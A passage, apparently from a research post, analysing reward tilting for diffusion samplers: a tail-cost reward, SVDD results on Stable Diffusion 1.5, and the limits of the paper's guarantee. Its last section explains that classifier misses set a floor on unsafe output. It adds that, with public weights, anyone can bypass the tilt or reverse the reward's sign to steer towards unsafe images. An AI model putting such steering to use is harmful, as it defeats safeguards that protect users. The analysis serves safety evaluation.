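Samples with costs below η keep their probabilities relative to each other. With α = 1, a sample whose cost exceeds η by 2 becomes e^10 ≈ 22,000 times less likely relative to those samples. Any tilting sampler can use this reward once η is known. Liang and Yu find η with a one-dimensional search that reuses a single batch of base samples. The search could stop at the wrong minimum, so they add a small quadratic penalty to the objective.

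They tested the idea with SVDD, the method that tries several next positions at each step. The base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt asked for a cat, and the reward favoured images that compress to small files:

| Sampler | Mean reward | Mean reward of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −96.0 | −123.4 |
| SVDD, ordinary reward | −73.0 | −89.7 |
| SVDD, tail reward | −67.1 | −78.4 |

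With an aesthetic reward, the worst fifth improved only from 5.52 to 5.53. The mean file-size reward probably rose because the tail reward is five times as steep above η, so the same α gives a stronger pull. That doesn't seem to explain all of the tail reward's effect, though, because on synthetic data it produced fewer high-cost samples at all four values of α and gave a better trade-off between tail costs and likelihood under the base model.

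The guarantee in the paper's title bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's output and its target, given enough data to estimate η and the value function. It assumes bounded costs, a value function that a simple regression can represent exactly, and exact sampling of each tilted step. It therefore accounts for the number of training samples but not the number of particles. The bound is also loose. If costs span a range of 1, α is 1 and the sampler takes 50 steps, the bound multiplies the error in the value function by about 525. Doubling the range of costs raises this factor to about 78,000.

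### Unsafe outputs and the stored model

Tilting can make a model safer by giving unsafe images a large negative reward. Suppose 1% of the base model's images are unsafe and a classifier recognises all of them. A penalty of 5 then reduces their share to about 0.007%. If the classifier misses one unsafe image in ten, the share can't fall below 0.1%, however large the penalty, because the missed images aren't penalised. CVaR doesn't help, since it depends on the same classifier's scores. Fine-tuning with the same reward leads to the same minimum share if training reaches the tilted distribution.

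More particles or a stronger tilt can't lower this minimum. To measure it, people or a separate classifier must check the outputs that the first classifier accepted. Benchmark averages such as those for Adjoint Matching and DAS don't measure it.

Tilting also leaves the stored model unchanged. This works for a hosted service, where the provider controls the sampler and can correct a faulty reward without retraining. But if the weights are public, anyone can run the ordinary sampler, or reverse the sign of the reward to steer towards unsafe images. Singhal and colleagues' experiments with toxic text show how effective such steering can be.

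Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so every copy of the new model keeps the effect, whichever sampler is used. But it doesn't remove a capability completely. The tilted distribution gives a positive probability to everything the base model can generate, as long as the penalty is finite, and further fine-tuning may undo the change. The fine-tuned version also offers no protection when the original is public too, as with the pairs of models that *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* uses.
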